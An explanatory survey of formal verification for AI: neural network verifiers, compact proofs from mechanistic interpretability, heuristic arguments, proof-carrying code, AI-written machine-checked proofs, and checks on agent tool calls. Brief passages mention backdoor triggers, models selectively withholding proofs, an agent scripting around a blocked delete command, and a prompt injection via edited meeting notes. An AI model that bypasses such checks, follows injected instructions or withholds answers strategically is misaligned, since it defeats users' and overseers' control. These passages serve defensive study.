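An optimist can point to steady growth. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports 20 sets of problems, and the competition had 25 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. Problems that took days in 2017 now take less than two minutes. An AI agent has written a verifier that nearly won the competition. None of the tools ran on more than one graphics card, so they could use much more computing power.

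The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, which first appeared there in 2022. Since then, the tools have improved mainly on networks of sizes they could already handle. Manino and colleagues judge that networks with more than a few million neurons are still hard to verify. Better tools and more hardware will probably raise that limit, though the worst case will stay hard.

The gap in the kind of property that can be verified is more serious, because a faster solver would not close it. FEARL succeeds because a sensor can measure the distance to an obstacle, which lets its designers write the safety rule numerically. Nobody knows how to measure deception this way, so even a verifier with unlimited computing power would have no property to check.

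## Does understanding a network's mechanism make proofs shorter?

The verifiers in VNN-COMP use no knowledge of what a network has learned. They treat the network as one long calculation, and most of their proofs cover small changes to a single input. If we knew which algorithm a network had learned, we might be able to prove something about all its inputs at once, with far less computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such algorithms in trained networks.

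*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested whether understanding a network's mechanism makes proofs about its performance shorter. Running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy exactly, because the record of the runs is itself a proof, but that proof is as long as the computation. Nobody could do this for a language model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A compact proof is a proof about a model's performance that is much shorter than such a record.

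Each proof combines a program that calculates a number from a network's weights with a theorem that, for any network of the same design, this number never exceeds the true accuracy. The theorem needs to be proved only once, so the length of the proof depends almost entirely on how long the program runs. A program that always returns zero also satisfies the theorem, but its bound is vacuous.

### The largest of four numbers

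Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test every one, and the networks answer 99.92% of them correctly on average.

Each network has a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. The network computes the weights from the numbers, and Gross and colleagues found that the weight on a number grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one. The network then copies whichever number dominates the average. The number 50 gets more than 99.999% of the weight when the input is 50, 40, 30, 20, but only about 53% when the input is 50, 49, 49, 49.

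They turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies, which use different amounts of it. These are average results for three of them:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof relies on the fact that attention takes an average. Consider the input 50, 20, 7, 31. The last number has a special role because the network gives its answer at that position. If the network is right about 50, 20, 20, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31, as well as a few similar inputs, it must also be right about 50, 20, 7, 31. So it is enough to check inputs with at most three different values: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ (262,144) such combinations, which is why the proof is called cubic. The program counts an input as wrong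 whenever the network fails on one of the simpler inputs used to check it, even if the network gets the original input right. This lowers the bound by 4.6 percentage points.

The sub-cubic proofs don't go through all these combinations. Numbers far below the maximum get very little weight, so the program assumes the most damaging one instead of distinguishing between them. It also bounds different parts of the network separately. This makes the proof another 16 times shorter, but the bound drops to 70%.

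Explanations that matched a network better also gave tighter bounds. When Gross and colleagues used proof strategies that assumed a simple pattern in the attention scores, the bounds were tighter for networks that followed the pattern more closely, even when the proofs were equally long.

### Where the bound is lost

Some of the loss comes from assuming the worst case for each part separately, as interval arithmetic does. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before finding the worst case. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound would have been 35% instead of 70%.

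Small unexplained errors are a harder problem. The attention scores form a table of 64 rows and 64 columns, with one row for each possible last number. The rows are nearly identical, so a single list of 64 scores describes the table almost perfectly. But the network computes the table by multiplying four matrices. To save work, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying the matrices before multiplying them and bounding how much each simplification left out. The actual error in the table was small, but they could only rule out errors orders of magnitude larger, so the resulting bound on accuracy was vacuous.

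A rough calculation shows why. Each entry in the table is a sum of 32³ (32,768) products. If the errors in these products are similar in size and have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total error is typically about 181 times as large as a single error. Without a reason for the cancellation, a proof must allow for all the errors having the same sign, which would make the total 32,768 times as large as a single error. In a deeper network, this overestimate can recur at every layer.

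Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, at least none people could understand, of why such noise does not build up. AI might still find one that people cannot follow, but better proof search will not help if no short proof exists.

### Clock arithmetic and permutations

The networks that find the largest number have no ReLU units. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that do. They add two numbers modulo 59, as if on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the layer of 512 ReLU units, but they confirmed what the layer does by trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

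Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. For each candidate answer c, and for each of a few fixed frequencies k, it computes roughly

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once round the circle. To see that the two sides are equal, substitute u = φ + k(a + b)/2. By symmetry, the sine terms cancel, leaving cos(k(a + b − c)) times the integral of ReLU(cos u) × cos 2u, which is ⅔. The result is largest when c is the correct sum. Each ReLU unit supplies one rectangle under the curve, just as students approximate an area with narrow strips.

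This explanation leads to a short proof. Yip and colleagues set aside a part of ReLU that they could handle exactly, then showed that the slope of the curve never exceeds 2. The width and position of each rectangle therefore limit its error, and a program can add up these limits without trying any inputs. In their main example, the proved bound on the error was 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was only 3% to 5%. Gaps between some rectangles partly cancel overlaps between others, but Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to account for this. Their bound also applies only to the layer's output, not to how often the whole network gives the right answer.

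Compact proofs can also help to choose between explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two permutations of five objects. Two earlier teams had given different explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues proposed a third, which they tested against one of the earlier explanations as follows:

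1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which it prefers the right answer. In their explanation, symmetry makes this margin the same for every input, so one run is enough.
3. For each pair of permutations, bound the difference between the outputs of the real and idealised networks.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must be right about all of these.

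Proofs based on the earlier explanation guaranteed an accuracy of only 0% for every network. Proofs based on the new one guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but only 0% for about half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with a 0% guarantee did not fit their explanation. Among the 55 networks that showed no such mismatch, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7%.

A poor bound does not refute an explanation, because the people who turned it into a proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for the explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations of networks, though Jaburi also worked on the permutation proofs. Judging explanations is the main use of compact proofs so far. Checking one of the permutation networks took 2.2 seconds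 by brute force and 0.75 seconds with the compact proof.

### From one layer to a whole language model

People designed these proofs by hand, one task at a time, which would be impractical for a language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent activity in many layers of a model with one shared list of features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something people can recognise, such as a grammatical role.

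Let a be the model's real activity after layer l, and r the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. Let a′ and r′ be the same quantities one layer earlier, and let f be the function that the layer computes, so that a = f(a′). The distance between the real activity and the reconstruction is at most

‖a − r‖ ≤ ‖f(a′) − f(r′)‖ + ‖f(r′) − r‖.

The first term is the error inherited from the previous layer. If the layer can magnify a difference by at most a factor K, this term is at most K times the previous error. The second term is the new error t, which arises because the reconstructed activity does not pass through the layer exactly as the crosscoder predicts. If e is the limit on the error at each layer, then

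e(l) = K × e(l − 1) + t.

Suppose K is 2, each layer adds a new error of 0.01, and the first layer starts with no error. The limit is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After ten layers it is 10.23, over a thousand times the error from a single layer. The real error may be far smaller, since a layer rarely magnifies every difference as much as it can.

The new error is also large, because features interact. Adding up the separate effects of two features can give the wrong result. For example, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. The proposed proof keeps only the strongest feature at each ReLU unit and counts the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total on average.

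Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% with about 20% more reconstruction error. In one test, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% before.

The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for a single layer of ReLU units but vacuous for the whole model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* also doesn't fully treat attention or the steps that rescale activity between layers. The method could remove the need to write a new proof by hand for every model, but it doesn't yet prevent errors from growing between layers. Its measure of interactions may have other uses. In a model with a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour, interactions were unusually strong at the trigger, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples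 of it.

### Proving that an explanation is right

Two papers from 2026 work in the opposite direction, using general network verifiers to prove that an explanation matches the network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) studies circuits, parts of a network that researchers believe produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and comparing the circuit's outputs with the full network's on sample inputs. The paper instead joins the circuit and the full network into one larger network and uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs stay close for every input in a small region.

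The experiments used four small image-recognition networks. Circuits that passed the usual tests on samples stayed close throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The proved circuits did so in every case and were 2% to 26% larger on average, but finding each one took 3 to 50 minutes on average, instead of less than a second.

Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but it is hard to know when a circuit is as small as it can be. Suppose a network outputs x₂, which is 0 or 1, and a circuit has three components with the values x₂, x₁ and x₁. The circuit combines them by exclusive-or, which cancels two equal values. It gives the right output, and removing any one component breaks it, so a search that removes components one at a time will stop there. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with a single component. Hadad and colleagues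 prove that their search won't stop at a circuit that could be reduced by removing several components together, provided that adding components to a correct circuit never makes it incorrect. They also give conditions that guarantee this property.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verifiers to the tools that researchers use on language models. Researchers often read a model's features from an interpretable replacement network, which they train to imitate a layer or reproduce its activity. If the replacement does not match the model, researchers may learn little from its features about what the model is doing. Tests on ordinary sentences are not enough, because rewording a sentence without changing its meaning can change many of the most active features.

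For each layer, Ladner and Althoff take a region of internal states around those that reworded sentences produce. They measure the gap between the model and its replacement as the largest difference in any output number across that region. A verifier proves an upper limit on this gap, and a search for bad cases gives a lower limit. Both limits rise in later layers of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, so the replacements are less faithful there, not just harder to verify.

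Ladner and Althoff then retrained one replacement, for layer 6, with the verifier's bounds in the training objective. This reduced the proved limit on the gap by about 90%. But only two or three of the 20 most active features for a sentence provably remained in the top 20 throughout the region. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, which often changes its prediction when a sentence is reworded. They also note that even a faithful replacement may have no feature for something dangerous that the model represents.

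These guarantees apply to one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from observed states and did not prove that every intended input leads to a state inside it. Joining the proofs would require showing that everything leaving one layer falls inside the region covered at the next. The region for layer 6 is still about five times too small. A certified gap could be used as the new error in the crosscoder recursion, but later layers could still magnify that error.

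### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to deal with unexplained noise is to stop assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded their project, has pursued this approach since 2022, when *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, proposed heuristic arguments. These arguments estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

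Suppose the inputs to the small network with units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The output of each unit then averages 1/3. From the ranges of the two units, we can prove only that the average of the product h₁ × h₂ lies between 0 and 4. Treating the units as independent gives an estimate of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The exact answer is 1/12 because the units share their inputs, and anyone who notices this can revise the estimate.

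A heuristic estimate like this can be much closer to the truth than a worst-case bound, but it is not guaranteed to be. Unlike a proof, which stays valid whatever people learn later, the estimate can rise or fall when someone finds a new argument. The lack of a guarantee matters most for a network with a hidden trigger. If several units act together only on one rare input, an estimate that treats them as independent may miss the behaviour that the developer needs to find.

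In 2025, the center published a conjecture about when such connections can be explained. It concerns reversible circuits that map 3n bits to 3n bits. Of the 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, a random circuit should map about 2ⁿ to outputs that also end in n zeros. If a circuit maps none of them to such an output, this is almost certainly not a coincidence. The center conjectures that every circuit with this property has a short explanation that a fast program can check, and that the program would reject every proposed explanation for at least 99% of random circuits.

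The program may therefore accept an explanation for a few circuits that lack the property, which a sound verifier could never do. The conjecture uses this weaker standard because there is probably not always a short proof that no bad input exists, for the same reason as with ReLU networks, but there might still be a short explanation.

The practical results are modest so far. An obvious alternative to any heuristic estimate is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways to estimate how often small language models produce very rare outputs. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity worked better than random sampling, but not as well as searching for inputs that cause the rare output and correcting for the search. In late 2025, the center made it a central goal for heuristic estimates to match or beat sampling with the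 same amount of computation.

In January 2026, it released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest network its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but failed.

### Why two companies changed course

Two prominent teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for safety (Nanda, Engels et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. Its main focus used to be a long-term attempt to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but it now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6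 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

Part of the reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to obtain. Lindsey also stresses urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers who read only a model's text may miss more of what it is doing. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems.

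The team can do much of this without a complete explanation. Investigating an incident may only require finding out what the model was representing when it acted. A compact proof needs a far more complete explanation, because it covers every input and its author has to assume the worst about every unexplained part of the network.

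## Can each output be proved safe instead of the system that produced it?

A proof that accompanies a single output doesn't require an explanation of the network that produced the output. Computer scientists worked out how to use such proofs in the 1990s to check programs from untrusted sources.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted an operating system's kernel to run small programs from untrusted sources. The usual protections slowed such programs down, because the kernel had to supervise them as they ran. Necula and Lee had the producer supply a proof in advance instead:

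1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which states in logic what a program may do and what it can take for granted when it starts.
2. The producer writes a program and runs a fixed procedure that turns the program and the policy into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the program and the proof together.
4. The receiver runs the same procedure on the program that arrived, and a small checker tests whether the proof establishes the resulting formula.
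5. If it does, the receiver runs the program at full speed, with no further checks.

Suppose the policy lets a program read bytes 0 to n − 1 of a network message, where n is at least 64. The program reads byte 14, which contains some number i from 0 to 255, and then reads byte i if i is less than n. The formula has one part for each read: 14 is less than n, and if i is less than n, then i is less than n. The proof is trivial. If an attacker deletes the check on i before the program reaches the receiver, the second part becomes "i is less than n", which is false when n is 64 and i is 200. The formula then has no proof, so the receiver rejects the program.

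If someone alters the program and the check still succeeds, the altered program obeys the policy too, so the receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the program. Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than filters with the older protections.

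The producer's intelligence and motives don't affect whether the proof guarantees the property in the policy, because the receiver examines only the policy, the program and the proof. A cleverer producer can prove more true formulas but can't get a sound checker to accept a proof of a false one. Motives still matter for anything the policy leaves out. A malicious producer could supply a filter that obeys every rule about memory but hides all messages from one sender. A cleverer producer would be better at finding such gaps in the policy, or a bug in the checker.

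### Claude's proofs about 239 test programs

For decades, writing the proofs was too much work for most producers. CompCert, a C compiler that its developers proved correct, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). AI models now write such proofs, and Kleppmann says he would choose AI-written code with a proof over handwritten code "any day".

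The fullest example so far is a project that Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026). It started from fuzz tests, which feed software huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to find crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests on more than a thousand open-source projects. Each test is a small program that passes its input to a library, such as one that reads images. The test already implies a specification, that no input makes the program crash, so nobody had to invent one for each library.

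Claude proved this specification for 239 of the test programs, which belong to 123 libraries. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny share of them. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports.

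Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". In this case it means the following:

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The compiled test program, including the library code it runs | Library functions that none of these tests reach |
| Inputs | Every input under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Behaviour | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | Whether its results are right |
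| Machine | One thread on a modelled RISC-V processor, with a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory | Several threads, libraries that load while the program runs, faulty hardware, and versions compiled for other processors |

An image library that turned every photograph upside down could therefore pass. Claude also had to patch some libraries before it could prove anything about them, and those proofs apply only to the patched code. It found no proof for other test programs, and Anthropic is publishing those programs' specifications so that others can try.

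One component with 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof, or some 1,600 for each line of C, compared with 23 for seL4. Machine code spells out many more steps than C does, and a proof also has to cover the library routines copied into each test program. There is also little reason to keep a proof short if no person has to read it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines, while Keles says a billion.

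Trying to prove that a program never crashes is also a good way to find the inputs that crash it, because the proof fails on those inputs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved, which attackers can often use to take control of the program.

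Two smaller results in the same project concern correct behaviour, not just the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal specification of Python's behaviour. Python has no official formal specification, so the project compared the interpreter with the standard one, CPython, on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed on about 850 programs, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases.

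### Proving more than "no crash"

Google DeepMind has since proved much richer properties of a widely used program. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that worked on libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One of the properties they proved is forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. Another is that a conversation becomes secure again some time after such a theft.

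The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, but the agents that searched for proofs worked alone. They needed much less help than Anthropic's coding agent did in Galois' earlier post *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, where it could complete many hard steps but needed an expert to act as its "project manager".

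Both projects proved things about machine code, the instructions that the processor carries out, so a compiler bug cannot undermine the result. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) extends this approach to the x86 processors in most servers and PCs. These are harder to model than RISC-V processors, but a proof about them applies to far more of the machines in use. Leip's team believes its proof is the first published one to cover everything a Linux process does while running a program of this type.

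Other teams prove properties of a translation of the code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) uses tools that convert cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents rewrote CPython functions in Lean one at a time and tested each translation against the original on tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent has accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of the total. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

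Bug reports like these are valuable even if the larger proof is never finished. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a similar exercise by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. With a couple of short prompts, he asked Claude to formalise a software kit for building agents and got 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that the exercise doesn't show that the remaining code is correct.

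### How often AI models succeed

How much proved code people can get depends on how often AI models find a proof. "Vericoding" means giving an AI a formal specification and asking for a program with a proof that it meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) collected 12,504 specifications in three languages. Models from 2025 solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a version of Rust) and 27% in Lean. An automatic solver fills in many of the proof steps in Dafny and Verus, whereas in Lean the model has to write much more of the proof. The problems also differ between the languages, so the rates are not directly comparable.

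Combining several models helped only a little. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of a set of 4,006 Lean tasks, and the other eight models solved few of the tasks it failed, raising the total only to 41.8%. Adding an English description of the task did not help. On one group of Dafny tasks, the models together solved 87.3% without a description and 86.6% with one. On a group of Verus tasks, the rate fell from 46.8% to 37.8% when a description was added.

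An easier test, DafnyBench, gives the model a finished program with the solver's hints removed, and the model has to restore them. The best result was about 68% when researchers introduced the test. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model later reached about 89%, and that about 96% of the programs could be solved by at least one model. It also notes that restoring hints is a much narrower skill than writing a proved program from scratch.

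All these figures come from models more than a year old. The proofs for libsignal and the fuzz tests show how much AI agents have improved since then, but the teams chose their targets and did not try to estimate a success rate for software in general.

### Models trained to prove their answers

The same idea works for answers that are not programs. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained small transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 48 and 18 the answer is 6. The model also has to supply two whole numbers u and v, here −1 and 3, such that

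u × 48 + v × 18 = 6.

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 6 divides both numbers. These two checks are enough, because any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides the left side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. If a model answers 3 instead, no u and v will work, because the left side is always a multiple of 6.

A model trained only to give the answer was nearly always right but could not prove its answers. A model trained on examples of accepted proofs proved its answer for about 60% of inputs, and further training that rewarded it for each proof the verifier accepted raised this to 78%. A model trained on examples that included the intermediate steps of the calculation reached about 96%.

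Ordinary accuracy is an average, so a user can't tell from it whether a particular answer is right. With a self-proving model, the user knows that every answer the verifier accepts is right and can discard the rest. But the verifier can't stop a model from selectively withholding proofs, so a model could still influence events by answering some questions and not others.

Some claims can be proved through a series of questions and answers, called an interactive proof. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls, and a model claims that the balls have different colours. The person hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours are the same, the model can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Amit and colleagues also designed their training methods for interactive proofs. The receiver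 accepts a tiny chance of error but can check some claims that have no known short written proof.

A proof can also show which model answered a prompt. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports on a tool that lets a customer verify this, at an overhead of 70 to 95 times. The tool would expose a provider that secretly substituted a cheaper model, but it would not catch a harmful answer from the right model.

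### Checking what agents do

AI agents act by calling tools, for example to send an email, delete a file or pay a bill. A developer can put an ordinary program between the agent and its tools to check each call against written rules before it takes effect. The rules hold whatever the model outputs, provided the program is correct and every route to the tools passes through it.

The rules often have to take account of what the agent has already done. If a shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to £100, the agent could still pay out £5,000 in fifty refunds that each pass the check. A better rule is that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid, which requires the checking program to keep a running total. Rules about particular commands are also easy to get round. If the program blocks the command that deletes files, an agent can write a script that deletes them some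 other way, so it is safer to remove the agent's permission to delete anything.

Rules can interact in ways their authors did not foresee. Amazon designed Cedar, a language for writing such rules, so that a solver can prove facts about a whole set of them. For instance, a solver could prove that no combination of rules lets a temporary account delete a database.

An attacker may also get an agent to misuse a permitted action. If a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in last week's meeting notes, someone who can edit the notes can have the report sent to himself. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed a system, CaMeL, in 2025 to prevent this. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the notes but cannot call any tools. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from, so a rule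 can require that an address taken from the notes belong to someone who already has access to the report. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for a system without this protection.

### Shields

A receiver can reject a program by not running it, and a shop can refuse a payment, but a robot in motion has to do something at every moment, and even stopping may be dangerous. A shield, like the one on Corsi and colleagues' robot, therefore replaces each unsafe action with a safe one. A simple grid example shows how to build a shield and prove that it works.

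Suppose a robot moves around a grid of five by five cells, with a charger in one corner. Its battery holds 8 units, each step uses 1, and the charger refills it. The rule is that the battery never runs out away from the charger. It isn't enough to block the step that empties the battery. A robot three steps from the charger with 2 units left has not broken the rule yet, but it can no longer avoid doing so. The designer's program therefore works backwards:

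1. It marks every state in which the robot is away from the charger with no charge.
2. It marks every state from which all moves lead to marked states, such as two steps away with 1 unit left.
3. It repeats the second step until no new states appear.

With 25 cells and 9 levels of charge, there are only 225 states to go through. The unmarked states are those in which the charge is at least the number of steps to the charger. The shield allows any move that keeps this true, and replaces any other move with a step towards the charger. That step reduces both the charge and the distance by one, so a safe move always exists. The proof holds for any AI that proposes the moves, whether it has a trillion parameters or chooses at random.

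Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, so that an agent would not break the rule even while learning by trial and error.

The guarantee limits what the robot can do. It has to keep enough charge to return, so it can never go more than four steps from the charger, and 10 of the 25 cells are out of reach. If the floor is sometimes slippery and a step may use 2 units of charge, the robot needs twice as much to return, and the shield confines it to 6 cells. If the designer doesn't know about the slippery floor, the robot goes further and may run out of charge, although the proof is still correct for the floor the designer described.

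### Which outputs qualify?

All these methods require a property that a receiver can check and that covers the danger. How much of the danger it covers varies a lot between kinds of output:

| Output | What a receiver can check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Program | It never reads outside its own memory | Whether it does what the user needs |
| Control command | The robot can still stop before the nearest obstacle | Whether the sensors detect every obstacle |
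| Hospital rota | Each shift has three nurses, and nobody works two in a row | Whether the rota is fair |
| Medical advice | Each dose is within the licensed range | Whether this patient should take the drug |
| Persuasive message | Every figure matches its source | What readers will wrongly conclude |
| Research plan | The cost is within budget, and no step uses a banned substance | What the results will make possible |

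A rota is one finite list, so the hospital can check it directly without a proof. It would need a proof to support a claim about alternatives, such as that no acceptable rota costs less. Programs need proofs because they will run on inputs nobody has seen. In each case, engineers can often strengthen the check when they find a gap, as the shop did with its refunds.

Proving an output safe is much harder when the output is a persuasive message. Suppose an AI tells a patient that 38 of the 40 people who had an operation were alive a year later. A checker can confirm both numbers against the hospital's records. But if 39 of 40 similar people who did not have the operation were also alive, the message is true but misleading. Requiring every such claim to include a comparison would fix this example, but the AI could still choose which comparison to give. To rule out deception in general, a checker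 would have to predict what the patient will believe, which depends on the patient as well as the message.

The facts needed to prove a research plan safe may not be known until the experiments are run. For example, the experiments may be what shows whether a new compound is a medicine or a poison. A laboratory can check each step as it comes up and set rules about which materials may leave the building, but it cannot prove at the start that everything it learns will be harmless.

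People can sometimes replace a question whose answer is hard to check with one whose answer can be checked. A hospital that doesn't trust an AI's advice about doses could instead ask it for a program that calculates doses from a published formula, with a proof that the program follows the formula. Doctors would still have to decide whether the formula suits the patient, but they would no longer have to trust the AI's arithmetic or motives. Someone who accepted only outputs with proofs could use an untrusted AI for software, mathematics and timetables, but would have to get advice elsewhere.

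## What can a machine-checked proof still get wrong?

Someone who accepts a program because it comes with a proof no longer has to trust the AI that wrote it. They still have to trust the statement that the AI proved, the definitions in that statement, the assumptions behind it and the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one that AI wrote:

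1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Software can do most of the checking for compilation errors, unwanted assumptions and kernel bugs, but a person has to compare the formal statement with the informal one. The software may also need a large computer. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to provide one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

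### The wrong statement

Someone might try to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This statement compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement, and failing to prove it would probably lead someone to the error. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to exclude zero but requires a, b and c to be less than 0 instead of greater. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement is true because it covers no cases, and a very short proof would compile.

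A formal statement can also be correct but weaker than readers expect. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Xena's questions to 26 Lean files behind the website's own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved.

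Specifications for programs have the same problem. CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. An AI has to write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference, then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave these tasks to three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent that could not prove the two specifications equivalent had to explain why. It could report that it had run out of ideas or time, that one of the specifications was wrong, or that both were reasonable readings of the description. Sosso and colleagues inspected the results from Claude, the strongest agent, and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 tasks.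 They sent these findings to the CLEVER team, who accepted every one.

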